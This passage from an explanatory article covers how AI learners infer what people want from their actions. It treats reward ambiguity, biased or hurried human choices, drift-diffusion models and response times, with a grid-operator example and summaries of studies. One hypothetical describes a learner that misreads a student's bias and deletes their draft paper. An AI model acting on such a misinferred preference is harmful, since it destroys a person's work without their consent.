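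Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with two built by imitation, all working with the same simulated person:

| Assistant | Actions the person needed | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next moves and makes them | 240 | 2% |
| The same, then trained to copy a human assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The comparison puts imitation at some disadvantage, because only nine recorded sessions with a human assistant were available to copy. But predicting the person's moves has a basic problem that more recordings would not fix, because a helper should often do something different from the person. While the person builds one wall, for example, the helper may be most useful starting on the roof.

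The advantage held in a study with 16 people, who each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant, and with an expert human assistant. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how it used corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person removed one block, it removed the other excess blocks.

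Engineers need a simulated person to train such an assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight simulations. Two only pursued the reward, one by approximating the Boltzmann-rational model and the other by planning its moves with search. Both predicted real players' actions poorly. The Boltzmann-type builder finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players finished 42%. Assistants trained with these two simulations performed worst, and those trained with a simulation that combined planning with imitation of recorded players performed best.

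This is evidence against using the Boltzmann formula for long tasks with thousands of possible moves, where people explore, hesitate and make mistakes that the formula doesn't describe. It is less relevant to a choice between two remedies on a screen.

People may also change how they act as they get used to an assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for a simplified, repeated game in which the person and the assistant both learn. Its bound on the assistant's losses depends on how many times the joint strategy changes and how hard it is to follow a moving target. If a control-room operator developed new habits, some of the assistant's earlier inferences would be out of date.

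### What the calculation takes for granted

The probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98 for the grid operator are only correct under four assumptions.

The learner assumed that the operator had exactly two remedies to choose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) showed that a wrong list of options can, in the worst case, lead a learner to infer the opposite of what the person wants. If the person does something that isn't on the list, the learner can at least detect the error and fall back on safe behaviour.

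The inference also depends on how the designer counts the options. Suppose the software lists ten slightly different but equally good generator reductions alongside the one switching action. The formula treats these as eleven separate options. One reduction then raises the probability of the layout hypothesis only to 0.63, because a person choosing partly at random would often pick a reduction anyway. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) avoids this problem in a block-building task by treating equivalent actions as one.

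The calculation used a beta of 2 and a value gap of 1, but only their product affects the answer. In *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate coefficient of this kind for each of 400 older adults, who described a supermarket shopping trip as part of a cognitive test. They could do so because the test fixed the goals, and therefore the rewards, in advance. A learner in a control room has to use the same actions to estimate both the operator's values and beta, which measures how reliably the operator acts on them.

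The learner assumed that the operator saw the same situation as it did and expected the same consequences. If the operator knew that a repair crew was working at substation 5, they would have reduced the generator's output whether they cared about layout or cost. The reduction would then not be evidence for either, and the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

Multiplying the odds by 7.4 for each reduction is valid only if the choices are independent of one another, given what the operator values. Jeon and colleagues make the same assumption when they combine several kinds of behaviour in one calculation. If the control room has a standing instruction to try generators first, ten reductions may reflect a single decision that somebody made years ago. The formula would still put the odds that this operator cares most about layout at almost 500 million to one.

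## Can actions alone reveal what the operator wants?

Suppose the log lists every option the operator had, the learner sees everything the operator saw, and there are enough entries to predict exactly what the operator will do in any state of the grid. The learner could still be wrong about what the operator wants, because many goals lead to the same actions.

### Many reward functions, the same behaviour

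In the extreme case, a reward function that scores everything zero always fits an expert's actions, because every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. The paper that formally introduced the problem, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. To choose one, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by the largest margin.

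Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every score, for example, doesn't change which action is best. A less obvious case is *potential shaping*, which adds points for reaching a state and takes them away again when the person leaves it:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the *discount rate*, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose that reducing generator 2 relieves line 7 in one step, while switching substation 5 needs a preparatory step first. We add 90 points for the preparation and deduct 100 for the switching that follows. With a discount rate of 0.90, the operator gains 90 and loses 0.90 × 100 = 90, so the two changes cancel and the better remedy stays the same. No amount of observing the operator's actions would show whether the true reward function includes these changes.

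If the learner knows exactly how the operator chooses, the ambiguity matters little. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, for instance, a reward of zero everywhere predicts random choices, so any consistent habit rules it out. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a learner will find a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, provided it has the correct Boltzmann model and full knowledge of the operator's policy.

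### Competent, perverse or indifferent

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer about what a person wants without knowing how the person chooses. They explained a person's behaviour using a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy.

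Suppose the operator reliably reduces generator 2 whenever line 7 is overloaded. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What the operator wants | How the operator chooses | What an assistant with that goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Lines within their limits | Picks remedies that work | Relieve overloads |
| Perverse | Overloaded lines | Picks the worst actions for that goal | Cause overloads |
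| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a routine regardless of reward | Anything |
| Attached to the action | To reduce generator 2 in this situation | Does whatever is most rewarding right now | Copy the operator |

Watching the operator in more situations won't necessarily help, because each explanation of the operator's actions can be extended to cover them. Choosing the wrong explanation can also lead to a large loss. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the data makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

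Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The shortest program that fits the operator's behaviour needs only a few more lines to describe an indifferent operator. Those lines run the planner on the reward function to get the operator's policy, then specify that the operator follows this policy whatever the rewards are. The indifferent explanation is therefore always close to the simplest one available. Turning the competent operator into the perverse one takes only a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner.

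The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably longer than the indifferent one, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full explanation would have to include why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the reasonable explanation is longer, and state this as a conjecture. The argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. But the case of the two minus signs is hard to avoid by changing the language, because almost any practical language can express them briefly.

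### What breaks the tie?

People judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. A learner also needs some to work out what an operator wants from the operator's actions.

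Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for assumptions weak enough to let a learner discover a person's biases from data. They started by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That helps the learner combine evidence, but it doesn't exclude the perverse operator, who could be perverse in every task. So they added one of two further assumptions:

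- The person is close to optimal.
- The learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

A control room could meet the last condition with training drills. If the instructor sets the goal, the learning system can compare the operator's logged actions with the best ones and allow for the same departures in real work. This only works if operators make the same mistakes in drills as on shift. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

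Assuming that operators are close to optimal is easier, and it rules out the perverse explanation. It is also the natural assumption in a control room. But it leaves open which small mistakes the operator makes. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Similarly, an operator who always starts reducing a generator's output three minutes too late may value those minutes of full output, or may underestimate how long the generator takes to respond.

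In early experiments, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases planned their way across a small grid. Learning the bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated planning, and the errors from that approximation were much larger than the benefit. The researchers concluded that learners would need a middle ground between relying only on data and relying on known facts about human biases.

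### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of the operator will be perfect. As Skalse and Abate write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small or large error in the inferred reward function.

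Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved a theorem for each possibility. They measured the error in the model by how much the probability distribution of the person's actual choices differs from the one the model predicts, using a standard measure called *KL divergence*. They measured the error in the reward function by the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

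The pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how far to reduce a generator's output. For any log and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, yet the squared error in their inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible value. The recorded actions even have the highest probability density of any this person could take.

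Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1, which we can treat as an operator choosing how much of a generator's output to cut. The log has one entry, a cut of 1, and the learner concludes that the operator likes large cuts. In fact the operator likes small cuts, but also has a very strong preference for values extremely close to 1. That range is so narrow that the operator would almost never choose a value in it, so the learner's model is nearly right about the operator's behaviour in general and wrong only about the one action in the log.

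The proof can construct such a person only if the log is known in advance, because the bias must apply to exactly the recorded actions and not to almost identical ones. Real biases aren't that specific, since an operator who favors cutting 5 megawatts would presumably also favor cutting 5.01. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the result unlikely to matter in practice.

Their optimistic theorem excludes these cases by assuming that both the person's policy and the model are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Then

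E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

where θ* and θ̃ are the true and inferred parameters, and π* and π̃ are the person's policy and the model of it. The average on the right covers the situations the person actually gets into. The constant c says how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Since the left-hand side is squared, the model's divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve the guaranteed error.

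Roughly, log-concavity means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this seemingly natural rule. In that task, going up is the best move when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described.

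The theorem can also give very loose guarantees. When a person misjudges how likely each outcome is, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of that misjudgement times 2|A|R/(1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. In their gridworld, with five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000, so their experiments are more informative than the formula.

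In an 8-by-4 gridworld, a simulated person tried to reach a goal worth 3 points, past lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1 point. Each move had a 30% chance of slipping in a different direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value. In one set of tests the person underestimated the chance of slipping, and in another they undervalued later rewards. Across three layouts, small errors in the learner's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred value, and the value error grew less than proportionally with the model error.

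Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game. Ten real people then played a version with simpler controls. They tended to allow too little for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they moved the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play towards this policy, the error in the inferred pad position fell steadily.

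That is encouraging, but the model improved by moving directly towards the right answer, which a designer can't arrange without knowing that answer. The learner also had only one unknown number to infer in each task.

### When a tiny error is enough

Skalse and Abate object that the distance Hong and colleagues used to compare reward functions can be misleading. Doubling a reward function can produce one that is far from the original, even though both rank all policies the same way. Two reward functions with very small values can be close together even though they reward opposite behavior. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance based on how the reward functions rank policies. This distance is 0 if the two rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

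By this measure, if the learner's discount rate is wrong by any amount, its error isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5. In the substation example, adding 90 points for the preparation and deducting 100 for the switching makes no difference at a discount rate of 0.90, so a learner that assumes 0.90 can't tell whether to include these changes. But if the operator's real discount rate is 0.89, the two changes add 90 − 89 = 1 point to the switching remedy, which may make it the better choice. With a bonus of 9,000 and a penalty of 10,000, they would add 100 points. The learner may therefore settle on a reward function that would have led this operator to the opposite choice.

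Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions affect the world. But in their analysis, an error in beta is harmless if the learner knows the person's whole policy and beta is the same in every situation, because the error only scales the inferred rewards up or down. With only a few log entries, a wrong beta makes the learner too confident or not confident enough, and beta may vary when people make hurried choices.

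These results seem to contradict the optimistic theorem, which also covers errors in the discount rate. They differ because of which reward functions the learner may consider. Skalse and Abate generally let it assign any score to any step, including huge bonuses and penalties that nearly cancel out. In Hong and colleagues' gridworld, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the learner could not add such bonuses and penalties. Skalse and Abate call their analysis a worst case, in which a single counterexample is enough, and suggest that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of the problem. However, the restriction must not exclude the true reward function.

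This is a reason to give the grid assistant a reward function with a few terms that engineers understand, such as line loading, cost and wasted wind power, rather than a neural network that can score every situation separately. The short list might leave out something operators care about, but it gives the learner far fewer ways to fit an operator's mistake as if it were a preference.

### Mistakes can be informative

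In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found that a biased operator is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. They simulated people with many kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave the learner the correct model of each. In a set of small random tasks, every kind of bias except one in how people perceive gains and losses helped the learner more, at some strength, than perfect rationality did.

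One example is a walker on a frozen lake with a hole and two rewards. The larger reward is worth 4, and the smaller is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational walker goes around the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so an observer can't tell from the route what the smaller one is worth. A walker who plans only five steps ahead does worse, but the observer can tell, because this walker goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth something.

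Random errors can help for a similar reason. An operator who follows the Boltzmann model makes more mistakes when two remedies are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes over many choices shows how large the difference is. If the operator always picked the better remedy, the choices would show only which one was better, not by how much.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences for the learner to infer. They scored the learner by log loss, where 0 is perfect and about 1.39 means it has learned nothing. The loss was 0.69 when the driver planned three steps ahead, 0.82 with five steps and 1.38 with seven. With seven steps, the driver merged between the same two cars whatever their preferences. With three or five steps, a driver who cared enough about speed would overtake by going off the road.

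All of this depends on the learner knowing which bias the person has. Suppose another walker on the lake can look only four steps ahead and goes to a small reward at the bottom because the large one at the top is farther away than that. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model, with full foresight, concludes that the bottom reward can't be worth much less than the top one. In the random tasks and the driving task, using the Boltzmann model for people with other biases did far more harm than the biases themselves. It could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour.

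But the model of the operator's bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that represented short-sightedness with the wrong formula also did better than the Boltzmann learner. Chan and colleagues used simulations instead of real people because, they explain, checking an inferred reward function would have required knowing what the people really wanted, which is the problem they were trying to solve.

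### Modelling limited foresight

Short-sightedness is a plausible problem in a control room. An operator who is thinking about the next ten minutes may discharge a battery that the grid will need in the evening. A learner that assumes the operator has full foresight would infer that the operator doesn't care much about the evening.

Recent work tries to build this limit into the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence that people plan only a limited distance ahead and that the distance changes with the situation, including work by Eluchans and colleagues (2025) on how people adjust their planning to a task's demands. Earlier methods often used one fixed distance. Barnes and colleagues (2024) found that a ten-step limit predicted routes in Google Maps at least as well as unlimited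 foresight.

Kim and colleagues train several policies that share one reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps. Each policy has its own rough estimate of what comes later. Another network then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. They tested the method on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, and measured how often it correctly predicted a person's next action in episodes it had not trained on.

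| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning with full foresight | 55% | 63% |
| The same with foresight that varies by situation | 65% | 72% |
| Behavioural cloning, with no reward function | 69% | 79% |

Allowing for limited foresight clearly improved the predictions, although a plain imitator still predicted better. The inferred reward function changed much less. Its correlation with the one inferred by assuming full foresight was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not much lower than the correlation between two training runs of the new method (about 0.80 and 0.87). So the extra accuracy came mostly from a better model of how people plan, rather than a different estimate of what they want. Agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is right, since they could share the same error.

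The estimates of foresight are also uncertain. When a vehicle was near, the method gave more weight to short-range planning in the crossing task. It gave more weight to long-range planning in the overtaking task, but there each person's estimated shift varied considerably between training runs. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the method measures real foresight by changing how far ahead people can plan, for example with time pressure.

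## What does time pressure do to the signal?

Time pressure arises in control rooms without an experiment. Each remedy has its own deadline, so the operator's options disappear one by one. In the earlier example, line 7 was due to disconnect in fifteen minutes, and the operator had five minutes to choose the generator reduction. If switching substation 5 takes one minute, it stays possible until minute fourteen. If the operator switches at minute eight, a learner should not conclude that switching was better than reducing the generator, because it was already too late to choose the reduction. The operator may have let that option lapse on purpose, but the log doesn't show whether they did.

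A deadline also shortens the search for options. Viebahn describes the space of possible actions as large, and operators search it by hand. If thinking of a remedy and simulating it takes two minutes, an operator with five minutes can check only two, and may well carry out the first that works. The log entry then depends heavily on which remedies came to mind first. In eight experiments, Morris (2016) found that options that are good in general tend to come to mind, and that people consider how good an option is in the specific situation mainly when making the final choice. Habitual options kept coming to mind even when they were wrong for the task.

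Hurried and unhurried decisions also tend to concern different problems. Mussi and colleagues explain that operators plan preventive actions in advance when they can foresee a problem, when a remedy needs a long lead time or when the risk is high. In real time they rely on remedies that act fast. A learner could easily mistake this pattern for a preference for fast remedies.

### How haste changes a choice

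Even with a fixed list of two remedies, time pressure changes what we can infer from a choice. Psychologists often describe such choices with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until there is enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and moves up and down at random, but on average it drifts up at a speed v, the gap in value between the two options. The person picks the better option if the evidence reaches an upper boundary, b, and the worse option if it reaches −b first. Somebody in a hurry decides on less evidence, which the model represents as a smaller b.

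With noise of a standard size (a variance of 1 per unit of time), the model gives

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average decision time = (b / v) · tanh(bv)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The first formula is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options, with a beta of 2b. In this model, then, beta is not a fixed trait of the operator, because it changes with how much evidence the operator waits for.

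Suppose switching is worth 1 more than reducing the generator. With a boundary of 1, the operator switches 88% of the time. If haste lowers the boundary to 0.25, they switch only 62% of the time, and the average decision takes less than a tenth as long. A learner that still uses the unhurried beta of 2 will infer a gap of 0.25, a quarter of the true one. It still ranks the two remedies correctly, but it may make bad trade-offs. If switching also carried a penalty of 0.5, the learner would wrongly recommend reducing the generator.

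### When habit reverses the choice

An operator who has reduced generators for years may lean towards doing so before looking at any evidence. In the model, the point then starts at −0.15 instead of zero. An unhurried operator with this leaning still switches 83% of the time, but a hurried one switches only 29% of the time, because −0.15 is already 60% of the way to the lower boundary. From the hurried operator's choices, the learner infers that reducing the generator is better by about 0.46, when it is worse by 1. The preference appears to reverse once the boundary falls below about 0.4.

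More data would help a learner overcome random errors, but not the combined effect of haste and habit, which can reverse the signal. Out of 50 hurried choices without the habit, about 31 would be for switching, and the learner could be fairly sure that switching was better. With the habit, only about 14 would be, and the learner would become more confident of the wrong answer with more data.

Under time pressure, an operator's first reaction could come from an old routine or from the proposal at the top of the assistant's panel. Researchers who study prejudice use time pressure deliberately to capture first reactions. *Picturing Perceptions* (2026), a toolkit for measuring bias, gives people at most five seconds per answer because they may correct their first reaction if they have more time. It calls such quick reactions "System 1 processing".

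The model describes a choice between two known options, often made within seconds. A grid operator may take minutes, consider several remedies and discover some of them while deciding. The percentages therefore illustrate how a reversal can happen but don't predict how often to expect one in a control room.

### Choosing films against the clock

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether algorithms learn more bias from hurried choices. Participants in an online experiment chose four films from a list of 42, shown three at a time. Each film came with a real review recommending it, but the researchers assigned the recommenders' names at random, so the race or gender a name suggested gave no information about the film. They measured how much more often participants chose films recommended by someone of their own race or gender (the "own group").

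The researchers told half the participants that they had 15 minutes and that this was plenty. They told the others that they had five minutes and that this wasn't much, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. One participant said the clock brought back the stress of playing a Zelda video game.

Agan and colleagues then trained one model on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. Both learned to predict which films a person would choose from ten facts about the film, its recommender and the person choosing. The researchers compared how the two models ranked films for the same group of people, whose choices they had kept out of training.

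| | People's extra chance of choosing an own-group film | Places by which the algorithm ranked own-group films higher |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (981 people), unhurried | 0.9 percentage points | 1.0 |
| Experiment 1, rushed | 3.0 points | 2.7 |
| Experiment 2 (753 white men), unhurried | 0.8 points | 1.9 |
| Experiment 2, rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 |

These figures are the regression estimates. The paper's text gives slightly higher ones for people's choices in the first experiment (1.4 and 3.1 points). People in that experiment chose roughly 18% of the films they saw, so three points is a noticeable difference.

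The first experiment supports the theory at both stages, since rushing increased the bias in people's choices and in the algorithm's rankings. The second supports it only at the algorithm stage. Rushing had no detectable effect on people's choices, but the algorithm trained on rushed choices was again the more biased one. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which removes much of the noise and makes a small bias easier to detect. Ranking can then enlarge the bias, because a tiny difference in predicted interest may move a film past several others.

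Averaging and ranking can make a bias visible in an algorithm's output even when it is too small to detect in people's choices. But they could also enlarge a chance difference between the two sets of training data. The second experiment therefore shows that a recommender can amplify small differences, but it is weak evidence that haste caused them.

A third experiment tested how people choose from a biased list. All participants were white men choosing under time pressure. When the films were in random order, participants favoured own-group films by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. When an algorithm trained on earlier rushed choices set the order, that preference rose by 3.5 points. If the algorithm were then trained on the new choices, the bias could grow further.

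The researchers have since registered a larger trial, also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025). They planned to compare unhurried choices with choices made under a five-minute limit and a one-minute limit, because they did not know how little time would make people feel rushed. Each comparison was to include 1,600 white men. The design could reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points, the same size as the effect of rushing in the first experiment, so it could miss a somewhat smaller effect. The experiment was due to run in July 2025, but no results appear to be public.

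### Two Facebook algorithms

Agan and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real product by comparing Facebook's News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people said they thought less carefully about interacting with posts than about adding friends. If algorithms learn more bias from automatic choices, the feed should favour a user's own group more than the friend suggestions do.

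In the US, 662 people shared their screens and rated how much they wanted to see each friend's post among the first 60 items in their feed. Research assistants recorded each poster's apparent race. Among posts a user rated equally, those by people of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher than the others. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a rank 1.69 places higher. The researchers also checked friend suggestions for 436 of the participants and found no detectable bias. The data rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.19 places in those suggestions.

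The pattern was similar among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims. The feed ranked posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. For friend suggestions, the difference was about a fifth of a place, but the smaller sample can't rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

This fits the theory but doesn't show that haste is the cause. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two algorithms differ in other ways and that outsiders can't see how they work. The adjustments for posts and suggested friends also differed, since participants rated how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar they were with each suggested friend. The feed's ranking could therefore reflect how close two people are, although the result held when the researchers accounted for family members.

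People scrolling through Facebook posts decide quickly because little is at stake, whereas a grid operator working to a deadline may decide quickly even though the stakes are high. Operators are also trained, so their first idea can be a good one. The experiments therefore justify checking hurried decisions separately, but not assuming that they are wrong.

The number of hurried decisions matters too. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, a 2026 paper on recommender systems, argues that high-volume behavioural data contain a disproportionate share of fast, emotional reactions. A control room could have the same problem if a single storm produced more log entries than weeks of calm operation. A learner that weights every entry equally would then learn mostly from the storm.

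### Response time as a second signal

If the log records when an alert appeared and when the operator acted, the learner can also use the time in between. According to the drift-diffusion model, people decide faster when one option is much better. Response times are therefore especially useful when nearly all the choices are the same. With a boundary of 1, an operator picks the better of two remedies 98% of the time if the gap in value between them is 2, and almost always if it is 4. A few dozen choices may not distinguish these gaps, but the average decision takes about half as long when the gap is 4.

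Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, based an estimator on this idea. They count each choice as +1 or −1, depending on the option, and use the relation

average choice / average decision time = v / b

Their theorems indicate that choices alone quickly become uninformative as preferences get stronger, while choices combined with response times remain useful. They also used three datasets of people's choices and response times to simulate a learner that had to find each person's favourite option in a limited time. The learner made fewer mistakes when it used the response times. But each simulated person followed a drift-diffusion model fitted to a real participant, so the test assumed that the model was right.

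The formula gives the value gap divided by the boundary. If the boundary is always the same, every estimate is off by the same factor and the ranking of the options stays correct. But time pressure changes the boundary. The table shows what a learner would infer about the four operators from the earlier example if it assumed a boundary of 1 for all of them. The true gap is 1 in every row.

| Operator | Picks the better remedy | Gap inferred from choices alone | Gap inferred from choice divided by time | Gap inferred from both estimates |
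|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 88% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hurried | 62% | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Unhurried, with habit | 83% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Hurried, with habit | 29% | −0.46 | −9.8 | −2.1 |

If the hurried operator has no habit, their preference looks four times too weak when estimated from choices alone and four times too strong when estimated with the formula that includes time. The learner can correct for this by multiplying the two estimates and taking the square root, which cancels out the boundary. Li and colleagues tested an estimator of this kind from earlier work, and it performed less consistently than theirs. However, each simulated person in those tests had a fixed boundary, so they didn't test the estimator's main advantage.

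When the operator has a habit, adding response times makes the estimate worse. The hurried operator chooses the generator quickly and often, which looks like a strong preference for it, so the combined estimate also has the wrong sign. The times could still help expose the habit. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the basic model, how long a decision takes doesn't depend on which option wins. If operators consistently choose the generator faster than they choose switching in otherwise identical situations, the starting point may be off centre. But the difference could also appear because the value gap varies between situations that look identical in the log.

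### Stronger theorems and a failed test

Li and colleagues' learner chose which questions to ask, which a learner that only watches an operator can't do. *Preference Learning with Response Time* removes this requirement. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) proved that the variance of a learner's estimate can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards when it uses only choices, but grows only polynomially when it also uses response times. They also designed their training method so that small errors in predicting response times have little effect on the inferred rewards. But they assume in their main analysis that the boundary is known and constant.

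Echenique and colleagues let the learner estimate the boundary from the fastest decisions. Over very short periods, random noise matters much more than the value gap, so the frequency of very fast decisions depends mainly on how far away the boundary is. They proved that a learner can recover the average preference of a group this way even if each person makes only one choice. This is impossible from choices alone when the boundary is unknown, because the choices depend only on the boundary multiplied by the gap.

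The test of the method used 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The estimate's similarity to the group's average preference reached about 0.998 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for estimates from choices alone. The gain was small, partly because choices alone already did well.

The theorem assumes that everybody has the same boundary, but Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. Time pressure makes it vary. In a log that mixes hurried and unhurried decisions, the hurried ones would supply most of the very fast times, so the estimated boundary would be too low for the unhurried ones. A control room could instead group decisions by how much time was left to decide, and estimate a boundary for each group.

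A learner may also have to adapt to a new operator after seeing only a few decisions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a simplified neural network designed to do this without further training. The paper proves that, given only choices, the network can remain wrong about some people however many examples it gets, and that adding response times solves the problem. The proof covers a single-layer network, which can only apply one fixed linear rule to a summary of the person's choices, so a more flexible learner might infer more from the same choices.

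*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that a given person decides faster when their preference is stronger, and it ranks each person's comparisons by speed. With simulated response times, it needed only 61–83% as much data to match a method that used choices alone, but the evidence from people doing ordinary rating work is the least encouraging.

Kaufmann and colleagues then tried their method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The recorded times were not a useful signal of preference strength. They suggest that this may be because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, sort it into categories and explain it, all of which took time. The method could still work on this dataset, as its score on a separate benchmark rose by three percentage points when it used agreement between annotators instead of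 time.

### When the delay has another cause

An operator's response time has the same problem, because it includes reading the alert, running simulations and perhaps phoning a colleague. Li and colleagues found that ignoring the time people need to take in a question made little difference, but they assumed this time was the same for every question. The time spent on phone calls varies far more. If interruptions double the unhurried operator's average response time, the formula gives a gap of 0.5 instead of 1, even though the operator's choices and values haven't changed. Li and colleagues mention wandering attention as a limitation and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times.

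An outside deadline can make an operator's preference look weaker or stronger than it is. Suppose the operator knows from the start that switching is best, but waits until minute thirteen in case a new forecast makes it unnecessary. The long delay looks like doubt. If an alert appears one minute before the last time to decide, the operator has to act at once, and a guess looks like a firm preference. In both cases the deadline determines when the operator acts, so the model's link between speed and preference no longer holds. A late takeover from a self-driving car is also ambiguous, because the driver may have been slow to notice the danger.

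Agan and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't rely on response times. A platform could ask a small sample of users what they really want, train a model to predict where their behaviour differs from those answers, and use it to adjust the rest of the data. A control room could similarly ask operators to review some hurried decisions after the shift. They would need to see only what was known at the time, so that the outcome didn't influence their judgement.

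They also suggest comparing two behaviours, one more automatic than the other, and using the difference to estimate the bias. For operators, this could mean running the same overload drill twice, once with five minutes to decide and once with thirty. If operators choose the generator much more often in the short version, haste or habit probably accounts for some of those choices. Both versions must offer the same remedies, though, because extra time can make slower remedies possible.

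## What is learned when the operator misses facts or options?

An operator with plenty of time can still overlook a remedy. Take the earlier calculation, in which the operator relieved line 7 by reducing generator 2. The learner concluded with a probability of 0.88 that this operator cares more about a stable layout than about low cost, because switching substation 5 would have been cheaper. Now suppose the switching proposal was below the edge of the panel and the operator never scrolled down. The choice set then contained only the generator reduction, and the operator would have chosen it whatever they valued:

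0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

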